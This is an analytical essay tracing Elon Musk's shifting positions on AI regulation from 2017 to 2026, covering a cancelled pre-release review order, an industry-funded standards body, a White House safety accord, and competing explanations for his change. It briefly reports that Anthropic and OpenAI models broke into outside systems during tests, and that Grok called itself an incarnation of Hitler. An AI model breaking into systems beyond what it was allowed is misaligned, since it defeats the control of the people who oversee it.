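At the federal level, the main dispute has been over pre-release review, in which government or an outside body examines a frontier model before the public can use it. The Trump administration had preferred to leave AI companies alone, but in spring 2026 it prepared an executive order on such reviews, partly because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. Under the draft order, companies would have voluntarily shared new models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The draft would not have created a licensing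 system. It also gave the Treasury a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws in AI models, which puzzled some in the industry because other agencies usually did that work.

Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of 21 May, with technology executives present, but he cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI, had persuaded the White House to drop the order. These people said that Musk and others had appealed to officials who wanted AI to advance quickly, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. OpenAI supported the order.

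Musk denied this on X, writing "This is false" and "I still don't know what was in that EO" (executive order). He said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign the order. PYMNTS's *Trump Puts Planned AI Order on Hold* (2026) includes both the allegation and the denial.

Other reporting is consistent with both versions. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* found that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump could have made up his mind before he spoke with Musk, as Musk maintains. One of Axios' sources said that the order was delayed mainly because Trump "just hates regulation", and that Sacks hated the order too. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) called the reason unclear, and some of its sources mentioned that several chief executives could not attend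 the ceremony. Trump said he postponed the signing because the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

So the order could easily have failed even if Musk had not intervened. He issued a specific denial under his own name, while his accusers are anonymous. But he had an obvious interest in denying it, and Axios had published details of the order earlier that week, though he may not have read them. The allegation that he opposed the May order is plausible but unproven. If true, it would be the sharpest break with his earlier position, because the order offered the government the early look at new models that he had requested for years, without compelling any company to provide it.

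Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. It asks companies to share models for up to 30 days before release, again voluntarily, and to help the government choose "trusted partners" that will get early access. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called this a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach. The change is smaller than that suggests, because leading developers already submitted models for voluntary testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. Cameron does not attribute any part of the cut from 90 days to 30 to Musk.

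### A slowdown, a regulator and an accord

By early September 2026 the White House was discussing a national AI regulator, and both remaining options left the industry in charge. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, describes one as a voluntary ratings scheme like Hollywood's. The other, associated with Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by them. AI companies would likewise have funded the body that supervised them.

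Musk urged Trump to reject the Hassabis plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised on 18 September in *Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang Reportedly Urged Trump to Reject AI Regulator* (Abdullahi, 2026). Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke to the president separately. People familiar with the discussions told the Journal that the three worried the proposed body would concentrate influence among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trump did not go ahead with the plan.

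The worry is reasonable, because the companies with the most advanced models would probably supply much of the body's money and expertise, and they could write standards that suited themselves. Musk had asked for a public agency in 2017, so he could consistently oppose a private one that his competitors might dominate. This defence is less convincing given the Journal's account, in which the three men asked Trump to keep his light-touch approach and there is no mention of a public agency as an alternative. The objection is also to how the regulator would be set up, so Musk could have met it by proposing different funding or a government-appointed board.

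During these discussions, Musk endorsed a slowdown. On 11 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company and its rivals must slow down AI development. He promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's internal work and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would match the commitment. *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the Associated Press as reporting that Musk agreed, but mentions no comparable promise from him. Two days later Trump dismissed the idea, saying that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that would not happen.

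This endorsement and the report of Musk's complaint that European rules slow AI down came less than a week apart. Someone can want companies to slow down together and still dislike how Brussels would make them do it. But Musk told the governors that companies will race unless a regulator holds all of them back. If he was right, a voluntary slowdown is unlikely to work, and his agreement with Amodei means little without someone to enforce it. According to the Journal's sources, he argued that same month against the rules of one possible enforcer, the European Union.

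On 29 September Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, along with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) and *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) both list Musk among the signatories. *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft.

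The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls track a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
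- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Deutscher observed that the six companies already had several of the practices in place. The accord creates no legal duties, and Stan found no penalties or timetable in it. According to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint somebody to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people.

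For Musk, the outside auditor is the most significant part, since he had asked at Bletchley Park for a third party to watch the leading companies. He wanted that third party to be able to alert the public, but under the accord the auditor reports to the company's own board. The accord acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump was less open to the idea. Earlier that day he had promised that the government would not limit AI's development, and after the lunch he told reporters that the companies understood they had to "self-police".

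## Explanations for the change

Musk signed the White House accord, accepting that AI companies would largely police themselves, nine years after he asked the governors for an agency that could make every company stop. Most of his critics attribute the change to money, but commentators have also pointed to his dislike of "woke" AI and his politics, and Musk has given his own reasons.

### Commercial interest

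Musk did not own an AI laboratory when he spoke to the governors, but he has owned one since 2023, so rules on frontier models now cost him money. Two weeks after Trump's election, Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) predicted that his stance might become "less a matter of philosophy than of self-interest".

*Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) linked the calls that Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang reportedly made to Trump that September to the hundreds of billions of dollars they had committed to AI infrastructure. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) was suspicious even of the safety warnings that AI executives gave that month. It quoted Musk telling a podcast that when people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". Musk competes with both companies and had nothing to lose by saying this, but he also had good grounds for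 it, because both had recently disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests.

The main evidence against this explanation is that Musk endorsed SB 1047 more than a year after founding xAI, although the bill would have bound his company. But it would have bound his rivals too, and a company that is behind has less to lose from a rule that slows everybody down. The pause letter fits this reading even better, since Musk signed it just as he was setting up a competitor. xAI was apparently still struggling in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted Reid Hoffman calling its work on foundation models a "complete train wreck", a description Hoffman attributed to Musk. All 11 of xAI's other co-founders had left by then.

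Self-interest can explain both Musk's support for rules and his resistance to them, so it explains little unless it also predicts which rules he will support. CleanTechnica's *Has Musk Given Up On AI Regulation?*, from February 2025, argues that large companies often like strict regulation because they can afford the lawyers and their smaller competitors can't. On this view, Musk once wanted rules to protect his companies and now hopes to gain more from his influence over the government. This explanation fits SB 1047 badly, because the bill left small developers alone, and OpenAI and Meta, which were well ahead of xAI, opposed it.

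A more plausible explanation is that Musk accepts rules that burden his rivals at least as much as they burden xAI, and resists the rest. Documentation is a burden for a company with very few safety staff. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that leading laboratories usually publish with a new model. xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details. A company that works this way has an obvious reason to decline the EU's transparency chapter and to fight California's law on training data. But the burden of compliance alone does not explain why xAI agreed to sign the EU's safety and security chapter three weeks after releasing Grok 4.

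### Catastrophe and speech

CleanTechnica also offers a more charitable reading, in which Musk's position is "fairly consistent (even if bifurcated)". He wants government to control AI that might destroy humanity, but objects to rules against hate speech and misinformation, or anything else he considers "woke". Axios had described the same two attitudes as a contradiction and asked which of Musk's "two very different personas" would advise Trump.

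Musk connects the two attitudes himself. In October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that the most important principle in AI safety is to make a model seek the truth and be curious about the universe. He said that developers may drive a model mad if they force it to accept two contradictory claims. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to deliver a crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and kills them to resolve the conflict. The interview appears in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). Someone who believes this will see a rule that makes a model say false things as dangerous in itself.

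This explanation fits Musk's support for SB 1047, xAI's choice of which chapters of the EU Code to sign, and xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's AI law, which mainly concerns discrimination.

In practice, though, the line between catastrophe and speech is hard to draw. Axios pointed out that the Department of Energy was working with Anthropic to keep its Claude models from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon. Musk has warned about this kind of danger for years, but the remedy is to stop a model from saying certain things, which looks much like what he and others on the right call censorship. The distinction also doesn't cover transparency rules, since requiring a company to describe its training data does not make its model lie.

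Musk's reported opposition to pre-release review in May 2026 is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The draft order dealt with catastrophe, or something close to it. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, it would have given the government early access to powerful models and set up a coordinated response to AI threats against banks, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. If Musk helped to stop it, he was resisting the kind of oversight he is supposed to want.

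Musk denied opposing the order, and his company's behaviour gives the denial some support. Earlier that month xAI, Google and Microsoft had all said they would give the government early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. But a company might accept an informal arrangement and still dislike a presidential order that could become law. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites a report that David Sacks feared this. Platformer also mentions critics who worried that officials would use a licensing scheme to block models whose output expressed opinions they disliked. A person who shared Musk's views on speech could have opposed the order for that reason, but Musk can't use this defence because he denies opposing it.

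Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body is the best test, because Musk took a public position on it. Hassabis proposed the industry-funded body on 14 July 2026. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), it would test models before release under federal oversight, at first voluntarily and perhaps later under binding rules. The tests would look for cybersecurity and biological risks and for deceptive behaviour. Musk publicly endorsed the idea, as Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google* noted. Two months later, he urged Trump to reject it, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources.

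Musk was still calling the danger "very significant" that same month. If the Journal's sources were right, he changed his mind because he worried about who would control the body, not because of the kind of risk involved.

### Political alliance and the industry's turn

One explanation is that Musk changed his position along with his political allies and his peers in the industry. He last endorsed a binding AI law in August 2024. Within three months he was preparing to eliminate regulations for Trump, who had promised to revoke Biden's AI order, and much of the industry was moving the same way. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, describes a wave of donations to Trump from technology billionaires who warned that Biden's safety policies would crush American innovation. Sam Altman told senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models.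 By June 2026 he was urging Congress to fund testing at the Commerce Department and reject mandatory approvals, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

The timing weakens the political half of this explanation. Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, six weeks before he backed SB 1047, so the alliance did not stop him from supporting a strict AI bill in a Democratic state. If he had been keeping quiet about AI regulation for Trump's sake, he had a good opportunity to speak up after the two fell out publicly in June 2025, but at the end of July xAI criticised the European rules.

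Loyalty to Republican voters did not require Musk to oppose AI rules either. Kahn reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and more than 60 other Trump loyalists asked the president to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79 percent favoured government testing before release and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such measures and published the pause letter that Musk signed, so its figures may overstate support. Even so, Trump's supporters were plainly divided, and Musk could have sided with those who wanted the kind of regulation he had once called for.

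He still had close ties to the Republican Party. *Elon Musk Says "I'm not MAGA" following devastating GOP midterm losses* (Commander, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly $475 million for his spending on the 2026 midterm elections. After the Republicans lost both houses of Congress, he said he felt "pretty foolish" about the money and denied any "blind adherence" to the party's policies. In September he had endorsed Amodei's call for an AI slowdown, which Trump rejected, and this is some evidence for his denial.

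The industry's shift was also uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the May order. Semafor reported that OpenAI was also pushing for state regulation, with the White House's permission. By late June some executives were calling the administration's improvised controls worse than anything Biden had proposed, and asking for formal rules. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reported that start-up founders were still delighted in October when Trump told the industry to police itself.

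Musk moved away from a federal framework while some of his largest competitors were asking for one of some kind. He also moved further than most executives, since he had called for a regulator years before ChatGPT and then led the government's deregulation campaign himself. A general change of mood in the industry does not explain either difference.

### Musk's own account

Musk's oldest explanation is that he gave up. "This was futile. I tried for years. Nobody listened," he told the podcaster Joe Rogan in September 2018 of his efforts to slow AI down and have it regulated (TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* (2018)). He also repeated the complaint he had made to the governors, that regulation comes slowly, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI*. His frustration was probably real, but he went on campaigning for another six years. By 2026 governments were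 also listening. The White House had a voluntary review order ready to sign in May, so futility is a poor reason for Musk to have opposed it, if he did oppose it.

More recently he has argued that nobody can stop AI, so he should help build it. In July 2026 the editor of The Economist asked whether he would board a rocket that had a 10 to 20 percent chance of exploding, roughly the odds he has given of AI ending humanity. He said he would, and that people could only make the bad outcome less likely. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* reports that he also said he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, and preferred to be involved and influence it.

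In October, Isaacson asked Musk how he had gone from calling for a pause to building a model of his own. Musk replied that he had never denied the threat and that no individual could stop a worldwide race. He said he could either watch or take part, and taking part might at least let him correct the technology's course.

That reasonably explains why he builds AI, but not why he would resist rules on it. In 2017 he used the same premise to argue for a regulator. If no individual can halt the race, there is a stronger case for a public authority that can.

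In August 2026 he went further, telling the staff of Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that if nobody can control such an AI, it hardly matters who builds it. Musk could reply that the builder chooses what the system values before people lose control of it, and he believes that a truth-seeking, curious AI would find humanity worth keeping. But this reply depends on trusting his company to choose well, and Landymore pointed out that Grok had called itself an incarnation of Hitler.

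Musk has come closest to explaining his change of mind about regulators in his comments on government. In September 2025, four months after leaving Washington, he said on the All-In podcast that the government was basically unfixable, according to The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025). In the Economist interview, he said it was "quite difficult" for an official without deep technical understanding to know whether a company should release a model. He instead wanted rival laboratories to have a week or two of early access to each other's models. Government would step in only if one company reported a problem that another was failing to fix, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (2026).

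Musk developed this idea at the All-In Summit in September. Companies would run their own safety tests on each other's models before release, and logs would show whether a tester had tried to steal the technology. He compared the arrangement to film ratings, which Hollywood adopted to avoid government censorship. According to 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he agreed with Amodei about the danger rather than any particular plan, and acknowledged that Congress might eventually create a regulator.

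Peer review could start at once, and competitors have the skill and the motive to find each other's mistakes. But they would also have a motive to exaggerate a flaw to delay a rival, or to go easy on one another. xAI had not joined the Frontier Model Forum, in which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats, though not unreleased models.

His complaint about officials is weaker than it sounds. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Mythos. In the United States, DOGE had cut some of the few federal staff who could judge the safety of driverless cars.

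Musk has expressed regret about his time in politics. *Suddenly, as His Empire Crumbles* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him telling The Economist that he "got a little too involved in politics" and "got carried away, frankly". That remark was about DOGE and did not signal a return to his old view of regulation. On 1 September he told a meeting of G20 ministers that new technologies should be "default legal" and that heavy regulation favours established companies over start-ups, according to *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a video summary posted on a web forum.

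### Where the explanations differ

| Measure | Binding? | About catastrophe? | What Musk or his companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Yes | Yes | Musk endorsed it |
| EU Code, safety and security chapter (2025) | No, but the duties behind it are | Yes | xAI agreed to sign |
| EU Code, transparency and copyright chapters (2025) | No, but the duties behind them are | No | xAI declined to sign |
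| California training-data law | Yes | No | xAI sued |
| Colorado AI law | Yes | No | xAI sued |
| Draft order on pre-release review (May 2026) | No | Yes | Musk reportedly opposed it, which he denies |
| Hassabis's standards body (2026) | Not at first | Yes | Musk endorsed it in July and reportedly opposed it in September |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No | Mostly | Musk signed |

In the table, Musk first rejects an AI rule in July 2025, and his clearest statement that government should come last dates from July 2026. If owning an AI company had been enough to change his mind, the change should have come in 2023. If the alliance with Trump had been enough, it should have come in the second half of 2024. The later dates are consistent with Musk losing faith in government while working in it, and also with his company having more to lose each year.

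The kind of rule matters more than either of those accounts suggests. Musk or xAI publicly supported four of the five measures on catastrophic risk, at least at first, and the evidence that he opposed any of them comes from anonymous sources. His companies rejected all the measures on other subjects. Musk's support for SB 1047 is particularly hard to explain by cost, because the bill would have been binding and expensive for xAI. Cost more easily explains xAI's opposition to the training-data law, which requires the company to disclose information but doesn't dictate Grok's output.

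Musk's reported change of mind about Hassabis's plan depends on who would run the proposed body. If Musk was protecting xAI, he would not want OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to set its standards, and might well prefer peer review, in which xAI would examine them as an equal. Distrust of officials explains the change less well, because the industry would largely have run the body.

A much better test of these explanations would be whether Musk supported a federal law that dealt only with catastrophic risk, applied to every leading company and put a public agency in charge. Such a law would cost xAI money without giving its rivals power or regulating what Grok says, and it is roughly what Musk asked the governors for in 2017.
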